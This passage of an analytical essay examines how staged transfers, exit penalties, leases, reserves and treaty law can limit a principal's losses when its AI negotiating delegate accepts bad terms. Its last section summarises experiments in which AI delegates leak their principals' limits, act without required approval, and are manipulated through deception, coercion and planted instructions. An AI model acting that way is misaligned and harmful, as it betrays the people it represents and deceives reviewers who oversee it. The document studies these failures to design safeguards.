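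The contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but parties that renegotiated did so after 2.2 years on average. The company alone asked for the change in 61% of cases and the government alone in 26%. Renegotiation led to higher tariffs in 62% of cases and lower ones in 19%. In 69% of cases, the company got more time to make the investments it had promised. Slides from the International Transport Forum, which draw on a later update of Guasch's figures, give an overall renegotiation rate of 68% and a rate of 92% for water.

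Some kinds of contract were much more likely to be reopened than others.

| Contract | Renegotiated | Alternative | Renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded to the bidder offering the lowest tariff | 60% | Awarded to the bidder offering the government the highest fee | 11% |
| Awarded by competitive bidding (without telecommunications) | 46% | Negotiated directly with one company | 8% |
| Required particular investments | 70% | Required particular results | 18% |
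| No regulator in place | 61% | Regulator in place | 17% |

Guasch suspects that many companies bid low because they expected to reopen the contract after winning. If so, an auction will tend to select the company best at renegotiating rather than the one best at running a water system. The low renegotiation rate for directly negotiated contracts offers only limited reassurance, because those companies could get generous terms at the start and had less reason to ask for more.

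These comparisons do not prove that any one feature caused the renegotiations. Water contracts differ from telephone contracts in many ways, and economic crises upset some deals that both sides had made in good faith. Guasch accepts that some renegotiation is useful for this reason. But the speed of the changes and the direction of most of them fit the theory of hold-up well. An unusually attractive offer from B may be a warning to a principal if B will soon be able to reopen the deal.

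### Designing the renegotiation

Guasch proposes remedies that would make opportunistic requests expensive without ruling out justified ones. The contract should list the events that allow renegotiation, and unless one of them occurs, the first tariff review should come at least five years after the award. A company that asks for new terms would pay a substantial fee, refunded only if the decision was in its favor. It would also post a large bond, and an outside panel could help the government judge its claim.

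In economic theory, *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) offers a more ambitious reply to Moore and Hart. In its model, the contract sets what happens if later talks fail and gives one party all the bargaining power in those talks. Both sides can then typically have the right incentives to invest, even though a court can't verify what they invested or what it was worth.

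In the relay example, the contract could give A all the bargaining power while letting B insist on the original terms. A would then keep all 50 units of benefit and build the station. B would get none of them, but its own investments would still bring it a return under the original terms, so the parties would have to set those terms high enough to make B's investments worthwhile too.

A contract can shift bargaining power by making delay costly for one side. For example, B could place a deposit that it gets back without interest when the talks end. If the deposit would otherwise earn 2 units a month, B loses 2 units for every month it holds out, while A loses nothing.

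This design needs someone who can enforce the original terms and hold the deposit, and it relies on those terms being acceptable. If A's delegate mistakenly gave B 70 of the 100 units, B can insist on all 70 however much bargaining power A has in the talks, because the clause that protects B's investments from hold-up by A also protects this windfall.

### Paying to leave

An exit penalty is a compromise between a binding contract and an open one. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other a sum fixed in advance. They designed these contracts for software agents, which often have to make a deal while better offers may still arrive.

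In one example, a buyer wants a job done and expects that another contractor would charge between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely. The contractor expects other work paying between 0 and 110. The buyer would therefore pay at most 50 for a binding contract, and the contractor would accept no less than 55, so they can't agree on a price.

The buyer and the contractor can agree on a price of 52.5 if the buyer can leave by paying the contractor 30 and the contractor can leave by paying the buyer 20. The buyer will leave if it finds a price below 22.5, and the contractor will leave if it gets an offer above about 87. On average, the buyer's costs fall from 50 to about 45.8 and the contractor's income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can accept an exceptionally good offer elsewhere and gets compensation if the other leaves.

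The contractor could profitably leave for any offer above 72.5, which would cover both the price and the penalty. But it stays unless the offer reaches 87, because there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave instead and pay it 30. The two may therefore stay in a contract that each would have been willing to pay to leave. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser proved that the best contract of this kind is never worse than the best binding one, since the parties can always set the penalties so high that neither leaves. Their analysis assumes that both sides know how likely the outside offers are.

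Exit penalties suit a principal with bad terms because it can leave without proving fraud or error. A could leave simply because it had reconsidered the terms. Sandholm and Lesser recommend this use for their software agents, which could sign based on a rough estimate and calculate more carefully afterwards.

The transfer discussed earlier would be worth either 40 or −60 to A. Suppose A signs now with an exit penalty of 15, preparations begin at once, and the irreversible part comes only after the review. A then has a 70% chance of gaining 40 and a 30% chance of losing 15, which is worth 23.5 on average. That is slightly better than the 22.4 from waiting to sign, and much better than the 10 from a binding contract. B also knows it will receive 15 towards its preparations if A leaves.

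Choosing the penalty is difficult because a low one allows hold-up and a high one traps a party in a bad deal. If B could leave for 5 units after A had spent 30 on the relay station, B could threaten to leave unless A gave it more. A penalty of 30 would at least return A's money. But as with milestones, B may talk A's delegate into a penalty so high that the right to leave is of no use to A. Paying the penalty also cancels only what the parties have not yet delivered.

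A modest exit penalty would also fail to preserve the insurance in Moorhouse's model because, as with escrow, the side that learned it would win could gain far more by leaving than either power owns when it signs.

### Programs that renegotiate before they fight

Two delegates may also fail to reach a deal because each insists on its own favourite terms. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies how delegates could avoid this if they were programs that could read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The first is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, there is no meeting and both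 principals get nothing.

A renegotiating program has a default strategy and a list of replacements for bad outcomes. It first checks that the other program can also renegotiate, then works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the defaults would clash, it looks up its replacement for that outcome, which must leave neither side worse off than the clash would. If both programs list the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

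A principal might worry that a program willing to renegotiate would look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a principal has nothing to lose by using such a program, as long as the principal is certain that other programs won't treat it more harshly for being willing to renegotiate.

The programs still have to choose the same replacement, which could restart the original argument. To reduce this problem, each program can accept a set of outcomes that may depend on the other program's code, and a shared rule then picks an outcome both accept. Under some further assumptions about what the principals believe, each principal does at least as well by having its program accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. That minimum is the least a side could get from any efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

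In the scheduling example, each principal is guaranteed 1, for a total of 2. The first or second slot would have given them a total of 4, but the programs can't guarantee that the principals will agree on one. The guarantee also makes insisting less risky. An assistant that gives way gets 1 for its principal, and one that insists can no longer get less than that, so both may insist every time and always end up with the third slot.

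The guarantee is weaker for resources that the parties can divide in any proportion. Giving all 100 units to B is efficient, since any change would take something from B, so the least A could get from an efficient outcome is nothing. The programs could still prevent a war that would leave both sides with less than they started with. The theory also assumes that each program can read the other's code perfectly and that both sides know what every outcome is worth to each of them. Seeing the code of today's AI systems would not be enough to reliably predict what a delegate will do.

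Renegotiation of this kind avoids hold-up because neither side can use it to push the other below its default outcome. For the same reason, it can't correct the bargain in which A's delegate accepted 30 units and left B with 70. That division wastes nothing, so giving A more would mean giving B less, and B's program would reject the change.

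## What limits the loss when the resource cannot be handed back?

Reviews, exit penalties and renegotiation can change only what the parties have not yet delivered. Suppose A's delegate has again settled for 30 of the 100 units, and the parties hand out the units in ten rounds, 3 to A and 7 to B each time. A loses 2 units a round compared with an even split. If A's principal notices after the fourth round and has the right to stop, A has lost 8 units but may still save the other 12.

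If B has already sent its first 28 units where they can't be recovered, A can't get its 8 back. Snapback could restore the UN sanctions on Iran, because a sanction is only a rule, but it couldn't recover the money Iran had already spent. A court could order B to pay compensation, but someone would have to enforce the order. A can still refuse to give more. Lockwood and Thomas showed that this is the only punishment available to players who can't take anything back.

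A's protection therefore depends on the tranches it has not yet delivered, and on still being strong enough to withhold them.

### Concessions that weaken the giver

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states dividing territory that is also a source of military strength. In each period, state 1 demands a share, and state 2 either accepts or goes to war. War harms both, and the winner keeps all the territory permanently. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. If state 2 concedes territory, it gets another period of peace but is less likely to win a later war.

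State 1 demands just enough to leave state 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and state 1 takes the same slice in every period:

Slice = c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is state 2's loss from a war, as a multiple of the value of holding the whole territory for one period, and δ is the discount factor. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory. If state 2 starts with half, it has nothing left after 50 periods, although nobody has fought, broken an agreement or made a mistake. If δ is 0.99, each slice is only 0.01%, but state 2 still eventually loses everything.

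The result depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. The table applies Fearon's formulas to two states that each start with half the territory, again with c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Change in the odds when 1% of the territory changes hands | State 2's first concession | Where the concessions lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | They stop immediately, at 60 to 40 |
| Half a percentage point | 1.8% | They shrink, and the division approaches 70 to 30 |
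| One percentage point | 1% | State 2 has nothing after 50 periods |
| Two percentage points | 0.5% | State 2 has nothing after 26 periods |

State 2 makes its smallest first concession in the case where it loses everything fastest, because a state that can foresee the later demands resists the first one harder. A small first tranche therefore doesn't mean that a principal's total loss will be small.

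When territory has little effect on the odds of winning a war (defence dominance), state 2 gives up land faster than it loses strength. It also values its remaining land more highly relative to the risk of fighting, so it eventually refuses to give up more. When small gains in territory shift the odds a lot (offence dominance), each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. The side that starts out clearly larger then absorbs the other, even if the smaller side makes the proposals.

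If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, A won't be able to retake what it has given away, but it will probably be able to keep the rest.

Giving up territory in small slices prevents war in this model only because state 2 can always give up a little without losing much strength. Some territory, such as the Golan Heights, gives whoever holds it a sudden military advantage. If state 1 is already strong enough to prefer war to its current share, state 2 may fight rather than hand over such territory. Both would be better off if state 1 could commit to not exploiting the advantage, but in the model it can't.

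Fearon shows that the contrast between offence and defence dominance holds under many bargaining procedures, as long as either side can fight instead of accepting. The result is less robust in the middle case, where the odds equal the share of territory, because the outcome there depends on who makes the demands. The model also assumes that both states know the odds exactly. A's delegate might not know which row of the table applies, and B would have good reason to tell the delegate that the concessions will soon stop.

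### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined, with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers to carry them. About 2,500 tactical warheads had also been there, but these went to Russia by mid-1992, well before Ukraine agreed terms for the strategic ones.

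Ukraine wanted security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling them, and a say in how they were dismantled. The Ukrainian and Russian presidents reached a deal in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks, and in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Presidents Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed to an exchange in stages.

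In the first ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, about a tenth of the strategic total, and its representatives would watch Russia dismantle them. Within the same ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help cover the costs of this first step. The remaining warheads and fuel would follow "in the shortest possible time".

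| What Ukraine received | How well the stages protected it |
|---|---|
| Fuel for its reactors | Well at first, because Ukraine could hold back warheads if the fuel did not come |
| At least $175 million in American aid for dismantling | Partly, because the United States could stop later payments |
| Assurances about its borders and independence | Hardly at all, because the promises had to last long after the warheads had gone |

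This part of the exchange went fairly smoothly, and the last warhead left Ukraine by 1 June 1996. According to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*, Russia was apparently still delivering some of the fuel after that, when Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

The assurances took effect in December 1994 in the Budapest Memorandum, which Britain also signed. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The other signatories had promised to respect Ukraine's borders too, but not to defend them. They had also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if an aggressor used nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there.

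The order of delivery also worked against Ukraine, which agreed to take the warheads off all 46 of its SS-24 missiles within the first ten months. These missiles were newer and more powerful than its others and carried ten warheads each. Washington and Moscow wanted the most dangerous weapons out of service first, but a country worried about its own safety would have disabled them last.

### Could Ukraine have kept them?

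Ukraine claimed a legal "right to own all components of nuclear warheads" on its territory. Russia's chief negotiator, writing in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs, regarded this wording as a way to claim the weapons without admitting it. Ukraine had the missile bases and had built many of the missiles in its factories, so it might eventually have gained full control of the weapons.

But Moscow held the launch codes, and the 1994 statement made Russia responsible for servicing the warheads and keeping them safe. The long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States rather than a neighbour. Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast, and keeping the weapons would have put the country at odds with both Moscow and Washington. Pifer points out that giving them up removed a major obstacle to relations with the West, and that by the end of the decade Ukraine was among the largest recipients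 of American aid.

Ukraine probably could not have used the warheads to deter Russia in 1994, but whether it could have done so by 2014 is much harder to say. If it could never have controlled them, the terms were reasonable, because it exchanged weapons of little military use for fuel and money it badly needed. If it could have, it gave up a deterrent for a promise. In both cases, the staged exchange secured only the fuel and the money. A duty that must outlast the last tranche needs its own security, such as a bond that lasts as long as the duty, and it is hard to think of a bond large enough to protect a country's borders.

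### Cancelling a treaty

Ukraine's complaint is that Russia broke its promises, so a finding that the original agreement was invalid would not help Ukraine. A party whose delegate accepted bad terms has more reason to want such a finding. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, that party could rely on error, fraud or corruption, or argue that circumstances have changed.

| Ground | What A would have to show | Why it might fail |
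|---|---|---|
| Error (Article 48) | A was wrong about a fact that was essential to its consent | A contributed to the error or had warning of it |
| Fraud (Article 49) | B's fraudulent conduct led A to sign | B told no lies and simply argued better |
| Corruption (Article 50) | B corrupted A's representative, directly or indirectly | It is uncertain whether a hidden instruction to an AI delegate would count |
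| Changed circumstances (Article 62) | An unforeseen change has radically altered what A still has to do | The treaty establishes a boundary |

The last exclusion matters for a value settlement because a treaty that divides star systems between two powers might well count as establishing a boundary. The rule keeps borders stable by stopping states from reopening them whenever conditions change, but it also protects a border that a state accepted by mistake.

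A would also have to act quickly. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on any of these grounds if it learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty were still valid. If A found out in the fourth round that B had defrauded it but kept accepting its 3 units a round, A might lose the right to rely on the fraud.

The procedure is also slow. A must notify B and normally wait at least three months. If B objects, the two parties have 12 months to settle the dispute before either can start conciliation, and conciliators can't impose a result. B could move a lot of resources out of A's reach in that time, unless the agreement suspends deliveries as soon as a party complains.

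### The temple of Preah Vihear

The International Court of Justice (1962) took a strict view of error in a dispute between Thailand and Cambodia over an ancient temple on their border. In 1904, Siam (now Thailand) and France, which ruled Cambodia, agreed that this part of the border would follow the watershed, the line that divides one river system from another. Siam lacked the means to map the area and asked French officers to do it. Their map, which reached Siam in 1908, put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the temple was on its side of the true watershed.

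Siam's interior minister thanked the French for the maps and asked for 15 more copies of each. In 1934 and 1935, Thailand surveyed the area and found that the map did not follow the watershed, but it continued to use the map. It did not raise the matter when it negotiated a treaty with France in 1937, or in 1947, when a commission met to hear its complaints about the border.

The Court held that a state can't plead error if it contributed to the error, could have avoided it, or had reason to suspect it. The Siamese authorities had accepted the map "without any independent investigation". A principal that signs whatever its AI delegate recommends would probably face the same objection.

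The Court also held that a state can't claim a border change because the area later turns out to be more important than anyone suspected. If A gave up a dull-looking star system and then discovered it was the most valuable of the hundred, this reasoning would not help A.

The International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia by nine votes to three and told Thailand to withdraw its guards, according to a summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). It also told Thailand, by seven votes to five, to return any sculptures and pottery it had removed since 1954. An order like this can help only if the objects still exist. Similarly, if Thailand had won its plea of error, the Court could have given it the temple only because the temple was still standing.

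### Letting a later AI judge the deal

Courts release people from contracts for mistake, duress or extreme unfairness, but rarely for poor judgement. In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse suggests a broader rule for early deals about the future, under which the parties agree to void their deal if a particular future AI model concludes that it was poorly conceived. He expects understanding to improve quickly once AI does most of the thinking, so a later model might find a flaw that nobody could have explained to the parties when they signed.

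The model would have to distinguish a mistake from regret. Suppose A's delegate sells a claim that has a 20% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worthless. The delegate accepts a guaranteed 18, slightly less than the claim's average value of 20, because A can't risk ending up with nothing. If the claim turns out to be worth 100, A will regret the sale, but selling was sensible. But if the evidence available at the time put the chance at 60%, the delegate made a mistake by selling a claim worth 60 on average for 18, whatever happened later.

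Both sales look equally bad once the claim has paid out, so the model would have to reconstruct what the delegate could have known. In a bet or an insurance contract, one side always ends up worse off and has a reason to claim that it made a mistake. Suppose 5% of 1,000 deals are ill-conceived, and the model voids 80% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. It would then void 40 ill-conceived deals and 95 sound ones. Parties who expect this will have less reason to rely on any deal, including the early power-sharing agreements that Moorhouse most wants to make possible.

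He also admits that a voluntary clause would not help the people most likely to make a disastrous deal, since they may not think to ask for one. Lawmakers could make such clauses compulsory. But B could still spend what it has received before the model's verdict is available. The parties should therefore schedule the verdict before the irreversible transfer, so that A can learn more before the transfer, though this causes some delay.

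### Committing less in the first place

Moorhouse thinks a cap is more robust than cancellation. His example is a rule that nobody may stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Russia in the 1990s shows the need for a cap. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with most of the wealth. If citizens could have sold only a tenth of each voucher, they would have kept the rest until they had a better idea of its value.

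A 10% cap reduces the possible gain from most trades as much as the possible loss, but it preserves more of the gain from insurance. In Moorhouse's race between the United States and China, each side values an even chance of winning all 10,000 units the same as a guaranteed 100, while an even split would give each 5,000. Suppose they agree to share only a tenth of the units, so that each is sure of 500 and the winner takes the other 9,000. Each side then has an even chance of 9,500 or 500, which it values the same as a guaranteed payoff of about 2,180. They get more than 40% of the benefit of the full deal by committing 10% of the resources. The winner also has less reason to break its word, because keeping it means giving up 500 units rather than 5,000.

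The cap has to cover all of a party's deals together. If A committed 10% of what it had left every year, it would have only 12% of the original amount after 20 years. A should also tell B about the cap before the talks begin, because otherwise A could not rely on the cap under the Vienna Convention.

A lease also limits the loss, because it returns the resource on a set date without requiring A to prove that anything went wrong. If B refuses to leave, it commits a breach, and a bond can protect A against that. A lease therefore replaces some of the risk of bad terms with a risk of breach, which negotiators have better tools to handle.

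Leasing works for resources that keep producing. The Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years, so a 1,000-year lease on its output would use up only 0.00002% of what remains. But if B leases an ice deposit and melts all of it, A gets back a site with no ice. The lease would have to forbid B from exhausting the site, dismantling it, settling a permanent population there, or using it to become too strong to evict.

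The parties could also leave some units unallocated. If A's delegate accepts 30% of everything, A loses 20 units. If the parties divide only 80 units and hold 20 in reserve, A gets 24 and B gets 56. Someone who later recognises the mistake can give A the whole reserve, which brings it to 44 and cuts its loss to 6. A reserve of about 29 units would bring A up to 50. Nobody has to recover anything from B, but the reserved units go unused until then. The parties also need to agree at the start who will allocate the reserve, or B may insist on 70% of that too.

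Finally, the parties can deliver the least valuable items first. Suppose A owes B ten lots worth 1 to 10 units, 55 in total. If A discovers a mistake after delivering five lots, it has given up 15 units with this order, compared with 40 if the most valuable lots had gone first. The drawback is that B's bond then has to cover the most valuable lot, because it comes last.

The lot A values least may not be the safest to give away, though. A barren star system might be worth almost nothing to A but give B a base from which to threaten everything else A owns. A should hand over the lots that most increase B's power last, even if it values them least, since giving them up earlier could leave A unable to withhold the rest. A might do better to keep such a system out of the deal or put it under joint control.

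### Reserved areas on the seabed

The law of the sea has used a reserve for decades. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. The Authority's founders worried that rich countries with better technology would claim all the best sites before poorer ones could explore any.

When a developed state applies to explore for nodules, lumps of ore rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt, it must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The International Seabed Authority (2024) then gives the applicant one part and reserves the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm.

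This protects the side that knows less. Suppose an applicant knows that one part is worth 60 and the other 40, but submits data that make them look equal. If the Authority chooses at random, the applicant gets 50 on average, no more than it would get from an honest division. It can gain only by influencing the choice. In practice, a commission of experts studies the data and recommends which part to reserve. An applicant might be able to influence that recommendation, a risk that a lottery would remove.

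The values were also rough estimates. Surveyors took samples 10 to 15 km apart in some reserved areas, but up to 100 km apart in others. The Authority says the data are too poor to classify the resources properly.

Twelve applicants contributed 1,390,549 square kilometres of seabed with nodules, an area more than twice the size of France. The Authority has allocated 502,411 square kilometres (36%) to seven contractors sponsored by developing countries. Its figures for the remaining area range from 839,218 to 963,119 square kilometres.

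Applicants contributed far less to the reserve where contributing was optional. For sulphide deposits, which are harder to survey, the Authority let applicants offer a stake in a future joint venture instead of a second site. Every applicant chose the joint venture, so there are no reserved areas for sulphides. Of the four applicants for a third type of deposit, cobalt-rich crusts, only Russia contributed a site. Applicants evidently preferred promising a share of later profits to giving up seabed immediately.

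The developing countries that received reserved areas don't necessarily control them in practice. In 2011, the Authority gave 74,830 square kilometres to Nauru Ocean Resources, which is sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru but is a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In 2025, The Metals Company applied to the United States, which has never joined the Convention, for permission to mine in international waters under American law.

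The Authority asked its experts to look into possible breaches of contract. In June 2026, the Nauru subsidiary asked an international tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July (Terra Daily, *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). At its July meeting, the Authority's council again delayed its rules for commercial mining and extended a disputed exploration contract, apparently this one (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

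Conservation groups sued the American government in September for certifying the company's exploration application without showing the public the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

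The reserve kept a large area from the first countries to explore it. But this was easier because the Authority had not yet allowed anyone to mine commercially, so nobody had much to gain by ignoring it. If the United States grants the permit, a company will be able to mine the international seabed without the Authority's consent. A and B would face a similar threat if a third power that never signed their settlement sent probes to the stars they had set aside.

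## Do these designs protect against an AI delegate's mistake or manipulation?

Staged transfers, leases and reserves give A time to discover that its delegate accepted 30 units when B would have agreed to 50. They help only if someone discovers this before B has received its full share. Recent experiments with AI negotiators show how delegates go wrong and how easily their principals can miss it.

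### Mistakes nobody planned

Some mistakes are easy to catch. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with one another over supply contracts. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before a weaker model signs anything.

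A's 30 units would pass that check, because 30 is better than nothing. Even strong models can settle for too little. When Alibaba's strongest model sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27% of the surplus. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A principal's share may therefore depend a lot on which company made its delegate.

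People may not notice this kind of loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without asking them to approve any deal. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The median price was $12, and for the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

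Of the 28 employees who had a different model in each of those two versions, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. That is about the split expected if one person in five could tell the difference and the rest guessed, though 28 people are too few to rule out that everyone was guessing. The employees also saw both results side by side, whereas A's principal would see only the deal it got.

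A delegate can also bargain well for the wrong things. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat about what each employee liked to read. An agent's ranking of two books matched its employee's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the employees, rather than because they traded badly.

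Opening offers have a strong influence too. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran 100 sales negotiations in which the same model played buyer and seller. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is a perfect match. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty, and the final deals followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed the agents' own priorities. Giving the seller a list of what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return.

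Besides bargaining badly, a delegate can breach its duties to its principal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as representatives in refund disputes, bills and private sales. In 48% of the agreements, the model accepted terms worse than its principal's limit, acted without a required approval or gave away confidential information. Many models told the other side the worst terms their principal would accept. A simple scripted negotiator's share of the available surplus fell from 70% to zero when Liu added one sentence revealing its limit, though the opponent was a program designed to exploit such disclosures.

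A settlement over space might involve many groups at once, which makes negotiating harder. In Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *From Chats to Markets*, the best model scored 42.3 out of 100 for reaching deals that were valuable to both sides. Average scores fell by 5.7 points as markets grew from one buyer and one seller to several of each. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) also warns that a single hostile participant can steer otherwise cooperative agents towards the deal it wants.

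### Deliberate manipulation

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries and household goods, and dishonesty gained surprisingly little. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, it tended to mislead the buyer about its own limit, but the buyer still got 58% to 70% of the surplus. The roles reversed when only the buyer knew both limits. In about two-thirds of trials, the side with less information opened with an offer beyond what the other could accept. The better-informed side made less extreme opening offers and conceded more, so the extreme opening offers seem to have mattered more than the lies.

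Nobody had trained those models to profit from lying. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to make as much money as it could, it got better deals and became less honest.

Manipulation worked much better when an agent was told to use it. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, told one AI agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another. In one test, the two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their principals. In three others, the target was a reviewer that had to approve or reject a request under written rules on privacy, software security or research methods, and every request contained a reason to reject it.

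| Instruction | Won its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed | Rise in reviewers' approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 19 points |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 31 points |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 6 points |

An agent instructed to negotiate fairly won its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. Deception was the most effective tactic and also led to the fewest failed talks. The reviewers usually recognised and disregarded threats but had more trouble with false statements. In the software test, they also accepted claims that their documents neither confirmed nor contradicted, and repeated them as fact.

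These results may overstate the danger, because Smith and colleagues ordered the agents to manipulate. The manipulating agents could also keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. But if B wants A's star systems, it could give its delegate the same order and let it keep trying.

How much an AI delegate gives away can depend more on which AI it is than on which AI it faces. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI agents play 1,049 games. In each game, one agent asked for money and the other held $100, with instructions to keep as much as possible. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. The rules did not allow askers to lie or threaten, so this is evidence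 about resistance to ordinary persuasion.

Some AI delegates entrusted with assets have done very badly. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish.

An opponent may not need a good argument to manipulate an AI delegate. Liu found that planting instructions in the opponent's messages was the most effective tactic on average, and models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. False urgency and invented rules had almost no effect.

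### What A can expect to lose

Suppose A and B carry out their deal in ten equal rounds, and A loses 2 units a round because of the bad terms. After each round, a reviewer checks the terms and has a chance d of noticing the fault. If the reviewer notices it, A stops and gets an even split of everything that remains.

A always loses 2 units in the first round. It loses another 2 in the second round only if the first review misses the fault, which has a chance of 1 − d. It loses 2 more in the third only if both reviews miss it, which has a chance of (1 − d)². Adding up the ten rounds gives:

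Expected loss = 20 × (1 − (1 − d)^10) / (10d)

If each review has a 50% chance of catching the fault, A loses about 4 units on average instead of 20. If the chance is only 10%, A loses about 13.

This assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the fault. But whatever fooled the delegate may fool every reviewer too, as can happen with an AI evaluator in escrow. A loses all 20 units when this happens. If the chance of it is 40% and d is 0.5, A's expected loss is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 4, or about 10.4 units.

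| Chance that a review catches the fault | Loss if reviews fail independently | Loss with a 10% chance that all fail together | Loss with a 40% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 13.0 | 13.7 | 15.8 |

With a 40% chance of a shared failure, neither more accurate reviews nor more rounds can bring the expected loss below 8 units. A would gain more by using reviewers that are unlikely to make the same mistake as the delegate. If the chance of a shared failure fell from 40% to 10%, A's expected loss at d = 0.5 would fall from 10.4 to 5.6. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 instead would reduce it only to 9.3.

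The employees' experience in Project Deal suggests that d could be around 0.2 or lower when principals review the results themselves. Principals may also miss the same fault every time, since one who thinks 30% is fair after the first round will probably still think so after the ninth.

A should also hold a review before the first delivery. If reviews are independent and d is 0.5, this cuts the expected loss from 4 units to 2. The parties lose little except time, though reviewers, like inspectors, can raise false alarms.

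The best schedule for preventing breach can be a poor one for limiting losses from mistakes. In their earlier swap, A and B needed only a very small bond because each tranche was two-thirds the size of the one before. If the bad deal followed that schedule, more than a third of A's loss would come in the first round, and its expected loss at d = 0.5 would be about 10 units instead of 4. Reversing the order would reduce the expected loss to about 0.7 units, but B's bond would then have to cover a last tranche worth a third of the whole deal.

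Even if a reviewer catches the fault, someone still has to correct it. In Liu's tests, the principal sometimes tightened its limit partway through the talks, and 13% of the agreements that followed satisfied only the old limit. So after a review, A has to check that its delegate is following the new instructions.

### Each renegotiation is another chance to be fooled

A review can lead to new talks, which give B another opportunity to manipulate A's delegate. If B has a 3% chance of succeeding each time, it has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty rounds.

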